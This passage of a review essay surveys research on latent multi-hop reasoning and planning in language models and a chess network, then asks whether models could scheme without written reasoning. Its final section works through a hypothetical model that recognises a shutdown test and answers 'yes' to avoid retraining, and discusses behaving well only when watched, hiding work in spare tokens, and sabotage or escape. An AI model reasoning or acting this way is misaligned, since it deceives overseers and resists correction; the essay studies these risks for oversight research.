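In every model, the bridge entity became readable in an earlier layer than the answer, as expected if the network takes the steps in order. Information from "Imagine" reached the last word in the layers between. The researchers detected this partly by blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time.

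The evidence that errors occur because the bridge entity appears too late is weaker. The wrong answers counted here are only for questions where the model could recall both facts separately. The bridge entity appeared later in those cases in four of the six models, but the delay was small in most of the four. Only Llama 3 8B shows a delay of three layers out of 32.

In a second experiment, Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They took an activation from a higher layer, put it back into a lower layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This procedure, called back-patching, lets a late result pass through layers that might hold the missing fact. A looped network does the same for the whole text at once. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

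Those figures are upper estimates, because the researchers counted a question as repaired if any combination of a higher and a lower layer gave the right answer. A network with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. With so many attempts, one may produce "Yoko Ono" just by disturbing the network, because she is closely associated with the song. Nobody could use the method to answer new questions either, since it doesn't show in advance which layers to choose. Still, the repairs are consistent with the later results from small looped networks.

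### Answers that appear before the middle step

The usual order may not hold for longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops in GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B. They found the usual order on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, however, on average the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2, while the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject only at layer 5.6.

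A network can't use a middle step to find an answer before it has worked out that step. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that the lower layers recall many related things at once, including likely answers, and that attention in the upper layers picks the answer that fits. The early recall would work like an intuition, biasing the final choice without going through the steps.

Their patching results limit how much this early recall can explain. They replaced activations with ones from a run in which they had added random noise to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, it fell further when they replaced activations in the lower layers at the last few words than when they replaced them at the subject. In Llama, replacing activations at the last words had a much smaller effect. Yet the answer appears first in Llama, whereas in GPT-J the four-hop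 answer appears at layer 9.5 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.4, though GPT-J answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly.

The questions may account for much of the reversal. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 275 (41%) of the 672 four-hop questions whose single facts it knew, while much larger models got no more than 12% of the four-hop chains in *ImplicitHop* from memory. A small model is unlikely to be so much better at chaining, so many of the questions probably have shortcuts. Biran's group removed such questions, but Liu and colleagues did not. A model that uses a shortcut doesn't need to find the bridge entity before the answer. If so, the early answers show that a readable answer can come from association alone, but they don't show how a model gets through a chain that has no shortcut.

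### Sums inside the network

Addition is easiest to see in small networks trained only on arithmetic. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) analyses a one-layer transformer that adds whole numbers. The network splits the problem into parallel streams, one for each digit, and uses different procedures for digits in different positions. It starts calculating late and finishes quickly. The small multiplying network described earlier also works digit by digit.

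When researchers study addition inside large models, they usually look for the numbers being added and their total, not the procedure that adds them. Brauer and colleagues looked for these numbers in sums of two recalled atomic numbers, such as tungsten's 74 plus carbon's 6. They applied the logit lens at every layer and position and checked whether the most probable number was either atomic number or their total.

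When ten dots separated the question from the answer, DeepSeek V3 represented the first element's atomic number most strongly at the first few dots and the second's at later dots. The total appeared in the top layers just before the answer. Without dots, the total was also readable at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were weaker there and overlapped. This fits the idea that extra positions help a model represent several quantities separately.

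When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable but the correct total was not. Brauer's group concludes that the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them. The missing total is weak evidence for this, since a model with the right total in its top layers would normally have given it as the answer. The readable atomic numbers are stronger evidence, because they rule out a failure of recall in many cases. However, the lens looked only for an exact match, so it could not distinguish a model that added 74 and 6 and got 81 from one that never attempted the addition.

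With no dots, when DeepSeek V3 answered the equations with nonsense variables, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position in the order of the calculation, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values spread across the dots but kept the same order from lower to higher layers. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to give the model more room for the calculation it would do anyway, rather than a hidden equivalent of written steps. This comparison uses averaged pictures from one task, so it can't establish that the model does the same calculation with and without dots.

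### Swapping what the dots hold

Every layer stores information about each position in the text, including the dots, in a key-value cache that later positions can read through attention. Brauer and colleagues found that without dots, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With dots, that share dropped to 3–4%, and the dots received 13–18%. The dots also attended to the question, so information seems to travel from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

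To test whether the answer depends on this route, the researchers copied the stored records for the dots alone from one problem to another. They used 500 pairs of problems, and in each pair the model had to add the same given number to two different recalled facts. With 100 dots, copying the records from the first problem to the second moved the first problem's answer from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens in the second. The model gave the first problem's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had originally got the first problem right and the second wrong.

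The model can still read the question directly, which may be why most answers did not switch. The researchers also tried a narrower swap between sums that shared one element and differed in the other, with 50 dots (53 positions, counting the surrounding text). Copying only the 12 positions where the lens had found the differing atomic number produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53. Copying the other 41 had a small effect and never switched the answer. This suggests that a number affects the answer largely through the positions where the lens finds it.

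On the equations, these swaps made the model give the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases, though that answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model's answer changed in about 35% of cases, so the copied records mostly disrupted the calculation without replacing it.

### Reading hidden values without knowing them

Looking for 74 in the activations is easy for a researcher who already knows that tungsten is element 74. An overseer checking a model for hidden reasoning would not know what to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a reader that starts from the activations alone:

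1. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers at every filler position.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across many problems, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question.
3. Add up what remains over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give the list to another language model, which doesn't see the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

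One list began with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", with 93 and 5 further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. For problems that the model under study had answered correctly, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, included the right values in its top guesses 82–94% of the time, depending on the task and model.

The judge raises these figures considerably. Without it, the right values were among the two highest-scoring candidates in 35–85% of cases. The lowest rate, 35%, was for DeepSeek V3's sums of two atomic numbers, and the judge raised it to 82%. When the researchers deleted everything except numbers from the lists, the judge's rate fell to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the true atomic numbers with random ones, its rate was still 39%. The judge was evidently using the elements' names, which appear in the question, so finding "boron" in the activations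 is not evidence of a hidden step, although finding 5 is.

The equations avoid this problem because their variables have meaningless names, so the words don't hint at the values. The middle value of the chain was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases without a judge, and adding the judge helped very little. This is the best evidence that someone who doesn't know the answer can read an intermediate result. The method also works on Kimi K2.5, a model with reasoning training, where both atomic numbers were among the top two in 81% of correct sums.

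Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a refinement called the Jacobian lens. It corrects for the change of format between layers. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in an activation affects the top layer at the same and later positions, and average this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in top-layer activation / change in this layer's activation)

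Multiplying an activation by J before applying the usual matrix gives the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers suppressed these word-like representations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning inside its activations. If this holds widely, more demanding latent reasoning depends on information that a lens can read.

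The choice of lens made little difference for the sums. When Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3, the two atomic numbers and the total were most readable at the same layers and positions as before, and accuracy changed by no more than two points.

### A hop that leaves no readable trace

Tools that decode a model's hidden states often fail to find a step that the model probably took. In Biran's experiment, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of its description in only 46–75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. Part of that shortfall comes from Patchscopes itself, which also missed the final answer at the last word in 14–29% of those questions, even though the model was about to produce it. The larger shortfall for the bridge entity could mean that some answers came from shortcuts that the filter missed, or that the network represented the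 entity in a form Patchscopes couldn't decode.

Several things would have to be true before a researcher could claim a hop with no readable trace:

- The model knows both facts and fails when the tester deletes the song title or one of the relations, which makes a shortcut unlikely.
- No reading method finds the bridge entity at any layer or position.
- The same methods do find bridge entities on similar questions.
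- Copying activations from a question with a different bridge entity changes the answer to match.

The last test should use a different description of the same person. A row copied from "the performer of Imagine" might carry only the song title, which later layers then turn into a name. If the model also answers "Yoko Ono" with a row copied from "the author of In His Own Write", a book by Lennon, the row more likely represents Lennon himself. None of these studies has run all four checks on the same questions.

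Some hops may be hard to read because, as Brauer's group points out, the logit lens can't detect calculation that happens in the pattern of attention, or in parts of an activation that don't affect the scores for words. In a star graph, for example, a network might keep track of its place by attending to the right pair without representing the node's label as a word. Steps are also harder to find if they have no short name, or if the model was trained to make its activations look harmless. The tasks in these experiments all have a definite middle value, and none of the models had an incentive to hide it.

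Outsiders can't run most of these tests on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, the models that do best on chains of facts, because only Google and OpenAI have access to their activations.

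## Look-ahead in game-playing networks and in text generation

Unlike tracing a branch of a star graph, choosing a good chess move involves an opponent. Chess programs usually handle this by searching through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), one of the strongest such programs, combines a search with a neural network that suggests which moves are worth trying. The network's weights are public, so researchers can leave out the search and examine what the network does in one forward pass.

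### A chess network without its search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a transformer that takes a chess position and assigns a probability to every legal move. Each of the 64 squares has its own row of activations, as each token does in a language model, but every square can attend to every other. A program that chooses its moves directly from the output of such a network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

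A chess network could play well without looking ahead if it had learned to recognise promising patterns. The researchers therefore kept only about 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, those that Leela solved and a much smaller chess network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The first move gives away a knight, so it makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

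If Leela works this line out, information about the rook's move should be in its activations when it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would be in the row for h4, the square where the rook will land. For each puzzle they made an altered board, for example with one pawn added, that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network. They then used activation patching, copying one square's activations from the altered board into the run on the original, and measured the fall in the log odds of the right move:

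log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Overwriting the landing square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds that Leela gave the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The researchers compared this with squares that had no obvious role, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move. Overwriting even the most important of those in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

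The information then has to move from h4 to g6, where the network decides the knight's move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. Setting the single weight that links the two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

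Some of Leela's other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the follow-up piece from carrying information out of its landing square, so the network could not account for what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. They also trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the follow-up's landing square from the network's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

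These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a later move to choose its current move, at least in positions like these. The researchers picked puzzles with one clearly best line, which makes a figure as high as 92% possible. They also picked hard puzzles, which favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the final set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually as a capture, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

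The opponent also matters less in these tests than the choice of game suggests. The tests used only puzzles where even the small network gave the opponent's reply a high probability, and disturbing the square where that reply landed did not have a comparable effect. The experiment shows that the network looks ahead past an obvious reply, but it doesn't show that the network weighs the different replies an opponent might make.

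### Longer lines and rival moves

Chess players call a move by one side a half-move, so the rook's checkmate is the third half-move of its line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Disturbing the landing square of the fifth affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh seems to be near the limit, since a probe found its landing square with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but that count includes the move Leela is choosing, so the furthest move is six half-moves later, three by each side.

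The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the later moves. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere, and hardly at all when the player recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply. This holds whether the pattern comes early or late in the line, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances. But one would also expect elaborate pattern matching to produce a mechanism tied to particular arrangements of squares, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't show whether the network is looking ahead or matching patterns.

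Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two first moves, each leading to a different line. Disturbing the landing square of one line's follow-up move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. A network that judged first moves without considering the moves that follow should not react this way. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and a chess program's search examines far more than two lines.

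### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela fails some puzzles that it has apparently solved internally. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles. In many of the others, which the researchers call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer ranked the right move first and later layers replaced it. Using nearly the same selection rules as the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

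Two findings make it less likely that one of the many layers simply picked the right move by luck. First, in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so the network dropped it only in its last stage of processing. Second, the forgotten puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. The landing square of the follow-up move was still unusually important, the same attention weight still carried information back from it, and a probe could identify the square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

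Leela usually replaced the right move with a cautious one. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour moves that keep the player's own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

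Caution is generally good in ordinary games, but puzzles contain far more sacrifices, and the network evidently stayed cautious in positions where that doesn't work. The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Leela learns to predict which moves a search would examine most, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the right move.

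A network that gives a wrong answer may therefore have computed the right one. DeepSeek V3's wrong sums, described earlier, look like a different kind of failure, because the correct total was not readable anywhere in the network.

### Agents that push boxes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues that found planning inside networks that play Sokoban. Bush and colleagues studied model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its actions without a built-in model of the game to search through.

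If game-playing networks learned to plan, they did so because planning helped them win. Some of the Sokoban research uses recurrent networks, which pass activations from one time step to the next and can therefore continue a calculation over several moves. These are more like looped transformers than like Leela, so we can't infer from them how much planning fits into one pass through a fixed stack of layers.

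### Whether a model prepares its later words

Researchers can often predict a language model's later words from its activations at the current one, which might suggest that the model plans them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the next word because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the next word requires, which also happens to be useful later.

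Ordinary training encourages pre-caching, because an error on the tenth word also adjusts how the network processes the nine before it. Wu and colleagues removed that part of the adjustment, so that each position learned only to predict its own next word. They call such a network myopic and measure what it loses:

myopia gap = loss of the myopic network − loss of the ordinary network

They first checked that a network will pre-cache when a task requires it. In an artificial task, some answers depended on a calculation for each of the ten preceding numbers, which was too much to do well at one position. The ordinary network did the calculations in advance and reached a loss below 0.1, while the myopic network's loss stayed at about 1, not much better than always answering zero.

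Real text gave a different result. At the size of the smallest GPT-2, the myopic network had a loss of 3.40 and the ordinary network had a loss of 3.28, a gap of 0.12. A network that could not use any earlier position had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text without ever preparing for later words, and breadcrumbs explain nearly everything at this size. The gap grew with size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues describe pre-caching in the largest of them as no longer negligible. They used texts of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room for preparation to help.

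*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in Google's Gemma 2. The researchers trained a simple formula to predict words up to five places ahead and checked which features of the activations it relied on. Pre-cached features contributed less than features that directly helped predict the next word. But the test used general text, and most sentences don't require a writer to choose a distant word in advance.

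Models seem to compute further ahead when the task requires it. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings that follow a formal grammar had computed little beyond the next few tokens before they began to write, while models trained to find paths had also computed information about much later tokens.

### Rhymes

Writing a rhyming couplet also requires looking ahead, since the second line has to make sense and end on a suitable word. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. When they activated features for "green",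 which doesn't rhyme, the line ended with "green".

These few striking cases come from a closed model. Three later studies looked for the same thing in models with public weights, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal among them. They computed the average difference between a model's activations after first lines with one rhyme and after first lines with another, then added it to the activations at a single position at the end of a new first line. Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed the activations towards the sound "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

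*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a stricter standard, counting an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word and also shapes the words in between to lead up to it. After "The capital of Texas", for instance, a model may already represent "Austin", but this does not count as a plan because the model would write the next word, "is", anyway.

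Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more could be pushed towards a new rhyme, though the largest, with 14 billion, then produced it only about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but not in ways that made the new rhyme easier to reach. Near the end of the second line, the network seems to retrieve the sound it has to match from the end of the first. It plans only short phrases, such as "in the night".

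Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, explain much of the disagreement by separating two positions in the prompt. The first is the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Changing the activations there will change the second line even if the model prepares nothing in advance and only uses that word when it reaches the rhyme. The second is the line break that follows. It has no rhyme sound of its own, so if the activations there affect the second line's ending, that is better evidence of preparation. They tested 14 models by copying activations from, say, a line ending in "fear" into one ending in "fright". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the line the activations came from.

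| Model | Last word overwritten | Line break overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the line break. Around layer 30, a few attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of five of these heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing all activations at the line break in the best single layer (63%). The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, but the difference from the other models is far too large for that to matter.

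A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families, and more clearly as models grew, but Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B made almost no use of it. Probing alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of what these two models do with the rhyme. On ordinary text, by contrast, the same kind of probe predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies.

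Maar and colleagues had also found that pushing on the line break worked well only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, so the measurements mostly agree. Their wider claim now rests on a separate test, in which they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words already favoured that rhyme. The first line's topic might explain this, since a line about birds is likely to end in "sing" anyway. But lines pushed towards a new rhyme led to it about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. Most models therefore shape a line towards its rhyme to some extent, even if they work from the first line's last word.

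### Does planning grow with size?

Short-range preparation improves with model size, as the earlier example of choosing "an" before "accountant" suggested. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a" after such prompts, while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a similar test, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are" instead of "there is".

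The researchers tested whether a simple association between "accountant" and "an" could explain this without any planning. They strengthened the "accountant" features while holding the network's other features fixed, so that the strengthened features could affect the next word only directly. The improvement largely disappeared, so the choice of article evidently goes through an intermediate step.

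The ability to prepare a whole line in advance is less closely related to model size. Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, but Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, does not. Something in the Gemma models' design or training probably matters, but nobody has identified it. Maar and colleagues also found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their pretrained versions, so training after pretraining may contribute.

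### From a chessboard to a language model

Evidence of planning is easier to interpret in chess than in text. A puzzle has a known best line, so researchers know which later move to look for and on which square. Leela also outputs only one move at a time, so information about the rook's checkmate is useful only for choosing the knight move, whereas a language model will need the rhyme later whether or not it plans. The chess experiments thus meet the harder half of the standard that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets for text, which is that a later step influences an earlier one. Nobody can test the other half in the same way, because Leela analyses the board afresh after every move and doesn't carry a plan forward.

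The text experiments require much less look-ahead. Ending a line on "rabbit" takes one goal and some words that fit it. No step in between depends on the result of another, whereas the checkmate on h4 depends on the capture on g6. These experiments show that language models can hold a goal without writing it down, but they don't measure how many dependent steps a model can work out from that goal.

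Leela shows that a transformer with 15 layers can look several half-moves ahead in one pass, so the architecture does not make this impossible. It is weaker evidence about what language models have learned to do. Leela's training examples come from games in which a search chose the moves, so the network was trained to give the result of a search without doing one. This resembles training a model to answer without the written steps it once used, and it makes look-ahead directly useful. In ordinary text, preparing ahead lowered GPT-2's loss by very little. All of Leela's parameters also serve one game, and each future move has an obvious place in its activations, whereas a language model must learn where to store a plan. Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

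The difference in training between game-playing networks and language models may be shrinking. In pretraining, a language model is always given the correct earlier words, which made the Clever Hans cheat possible on star graphs. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own words, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests this could encourage more planning. None of these studies tested that idea by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning.

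The forgotten puzzles may have a closer parallel in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers could read a right answer from the middle layers, but the late layers replaced it. In one study this happened after the prompt gave false examples, and in the other because the model tended to agree with the user.

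## What these tests say about hidden strategic reasoning

A language model that schemed without writing out its reasoning would have to plan in its activations. Some researchers infer from tests like those above that current models can do very little of this planning, because a model that can't connect a few facts in one forward pass is unlikely to be able to plan a deception in one.

### The argument and its premises

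Balesni and colleagues argue in their introduction that if models struggle with two-hop questions when they can't write, that would be evidence that the more complex reasoning behind serious harms also has to be written out. Their own experiment with Scala then showed that models can sometimes answer such questions without writing. Xu and colleagues argue similarly from star graphs. In the main text they say that if unwritten reasoning is shallow in every domain, models may have to write out their reasoning on complex tasks. In an appendix they say that their work confirms a "fundamental necessity" to write and that this gives overseers a margin of safety, but a result on one puzzle can't confirm such a necessity.

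In the discussion under *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a reader asked Greenblatt what danger the multi-hop questions were meant to represent. He answered that poor chaining might be typical of a general weakness of current architectures within a single forward pass, but that it isn't clear what reasoning about scheming would correspond to in terms of hops.

Written out, the argument needs four premises:

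1. In one forward pass, a model can carry out only a few dependent steps.
2. The limit measured on facts and puzzles also applies to reasoning about people, tests and consequences.
3. A harmful deception takes more dependent steps than the limit allows.
4. The model has to work out those steps when it acts, and it can't get past the limit without writing some of them down.

If all four hold, a model that plans a deception has to put part of the plan into text.

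The tests show a limit of a few steps in the models tested so far, and on some measures that limit has risen slowly. Without worked examples, GPT-5.4 could plan only one step further on star graphs than GPT-4o, a much weaker model. But Pfau and colleagues warned in 2024 against assuming that larger models would have the same limits as those available then, and they were right about filler tokens, which newer models can use. GPT-6 Astra also seems to follow longer chains of facts than its predecessors. Any figure for the limit therefore applies to particular models and may be out of date within a year.

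### One deception, counted in hops

Suppose a tester asks a model whether it would let its operators shut it down, and the model is inclined to say no. A strategic model might reason "I am being tested, this answer would get me changed, so I'll give another." In more detail:

1. The wording of the question suggests a test.
2. The answer the model is inclined to give is "no".
3. Developers who saw "no" would retrain the model.
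4. Retraining would work against the model's current aims.
5. The developers want to hear "yes", so the model says "yes".

A network could do the first two steps at the same time, so the longest chain has four steps. On Greenblatt's chains of facts, every model he tried was at or near chance on four-hop questions. If steps 3 and 4 count as one, the chain has three steps, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly. The conclusion therefore depends on how we split a sentence into steps, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

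The steps in strategic reasoning are also more closely related than the facts in these tests. Greenblatt built his questions from unrelated facts, such as an atomic number and a Nobel Prize. Tests, retraining and telling testers what they want to hear are closely related ideas that ordinary text discusses together. A model may go from "this is a test" to "say yes" in a single step, just as it can treat "the 17th US president" as another name for Andrew Johnson. Greenblatt similarly expects the information an AI needs for sabotage and escape to be much more closely associated than the facts in his questions.

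But some steps in strategic reasoning could be harder than looking up a fact. A model has no stored fact about how its developers would react to an answer, so it has to predict this from what it knows about them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of research on deception by language models, lists three abilities that strategic deception requires: awareness of one's own situation, choosing actions for their expected consequences, and representing what others believe. Tests of whether a model can chain facts together don't directly measure any of these abilities.

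The tester would also learn very little from the answer "yes", because a model whose training rewarded agreeable answers could give it without any reasoning about tests.

### Why hidden strategy may be easier than the tests suggest

A model can use a deceptive strategy it learned in training without working it out at the time. In the star-graph experiments, models could carry out a search at depths where they could not have discovered the strategy themselves, and Xu and colleagues conclude that long unwritten strategies may have to be "explicitly taught or externalized". A model that has learned to give approved answers whenever a prompt looks like a test only has to recognise the test, however many steps it would take to reason out that policy. Fine-tuned models have already drawn conclusions that no training document stated, such as that City 50337 is Paris.

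Defenders of the inference can reply that a learned policy covers only situations similar to those in training. For example, the search that models learned on star graphs worked only a few steps beyond the graphs they had trained on. Defenders can also reply that a model may have arrived at the policy through written reasoning during training, which the developers had a chance to read. Both replies are reasonable when the concern is an elaborate plan in an unfamiliar situation, but they are much weaker when it is a simple rule such as behaving well when someone is watching.

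The facts a model needs to plan a deception may also be in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues noted this of a model working out how to pass a safety test, and they think the same may be true of a model looking for a flaw in a reward function to exploit. When Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt as tables, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on three-hop questions. But he expects an AI's best opportunities to sabotage or escape to come when the relevant information is not in the prompt.

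Long tasks help a model in a more limited way. An agent that writes thousands of words of ordinary code or reports runs a forward pass for every token, and it can use some of that capacity for something else. Greenblatt therefore considers his scores with filler the most representative for judging the risk, since a model will usually have spare tokens somewhere. But spare tokens, like filler, let the model do more work in parallel without lengthening the chain of steps.

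A model can get around the limit on how many steps it can reason through in a single pass if the text it produces carries a result forward. For example, an agent that chose one software package over another for a hidden reason can read that choice in the text on the next pass and take the next step from there. The reason never appears in the text, but the actions do, so someone who examines them has some chance of noticing where they lead.

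### Why it may be harder

Many impressive-sounding scores describe unreliable abilities. With six steps and ten branches, GPT-5.4's skill score was 0.36, meaning it named the right node about 42% of the time. Xu and colleagues' measure counts this as a success, but a model that was right only this often while deceiving someone would be caught quickly if its mistakes were visible.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model has to make ten unwritten inferences and gets each one right 60% of the time, which is Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions, it gets all ten right with probability

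0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about once in 165 attempts. At 99% per inference, it would succeed 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes that each inference has the same, independent chance of success. Opus 4.5 got one of Leo Gao's two questions right every time and the other wrong every time, which suggests otherwise. An average of 60% can mean that a model always succeeds on some questions and always fails on others. If a particular deception needs only inferences that the model always gets right, the model could carry it out reliably despite a poor average. A failed inference may also do the model no harm, because a model that doesn't realise it is being tested may simply answer honestly, and nobody will know that a deception was possible.

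Real plans also branch. Somebody hiding an intention has to consider what an overseer will check and compare ways of responding, but tests that use chains of facts or star graphs require neither. Even Leela, which trained on the results of a search, showed signs of comparing only two lines of play. Having to revise a plan is a smaller obstacle, because when a command fails, the error message becomes part of the text and the model can start afresh from it on the next pass. Planning is hard when the model must get the plan right before its first visible action.

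### Tests closer to strategy

*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) describes a test in which a model shows its answer by the language it begins to write in. A typical prompt tells the model to respond in German if 7 + 2 is greater than 3 + 4 and in English if it is smaller, and then asks it to explain photosynthesis. The model has to solve the comparison before it writes its first word. The test has 4,000 items in eight categories, from arithmetic to social reasoning. Hagendorff and Fabi gave it to 18 models, leaving out those with reasoning training.

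This resembles one part of the deception example, because the model's behavior depends on something it works out but doesn't write down. The social items also involve beliefs. In one, John sees a jar labelled "cookies" that contains buttons, and the model must decide what John will think is inside.

GPT-4.5 did best overall with about 75%, ahead of Grok-2 (67.2%) and Llama 3.1 405B (65.6%). On the social items it got 94.6%, and the next-best model, Llama 4 Maverick, got 65.2%. GPT-4.5 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to generate the items from templates they had written by hand.

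The right response in the main test is always the language other than English, so a model that switched whenever the prompt named another language would score 100% without any reasoning. To check for this, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 control items in which English was right, and the models averaged 86.5%. That makes constant switching unlikely but doesn't rule out the opposite habit, always staying in English, which would score 0% on the main test and 100% on the control. If a model ignored the problem and switched at random, its two scores would add up to about 100%, however often it switched.

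If GPT-4.5 did about as well as the average model on the control, its scores on the main test and the control add up to roughly 161%, so it must have used the problem. Llama 4 Scout got 11.5% on the main test, and with an average control score its total would be 98%, about what a model gets by nearly always answering in English. The test is therefore decent evidence that the best models do unwritten conditional reasoning, but not that the weakest do. Hagendorff and Fabi also concede that they can't reliably tell when a model switches to a rule of thumb. Even in the best case, the model only has to apply a rule stated in the prompt, while a scheming model would have to supply both the rule and the motive.

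Other tests examine theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The model has to say where Sally will look for it. Harder versions ask what one person believes about another's beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

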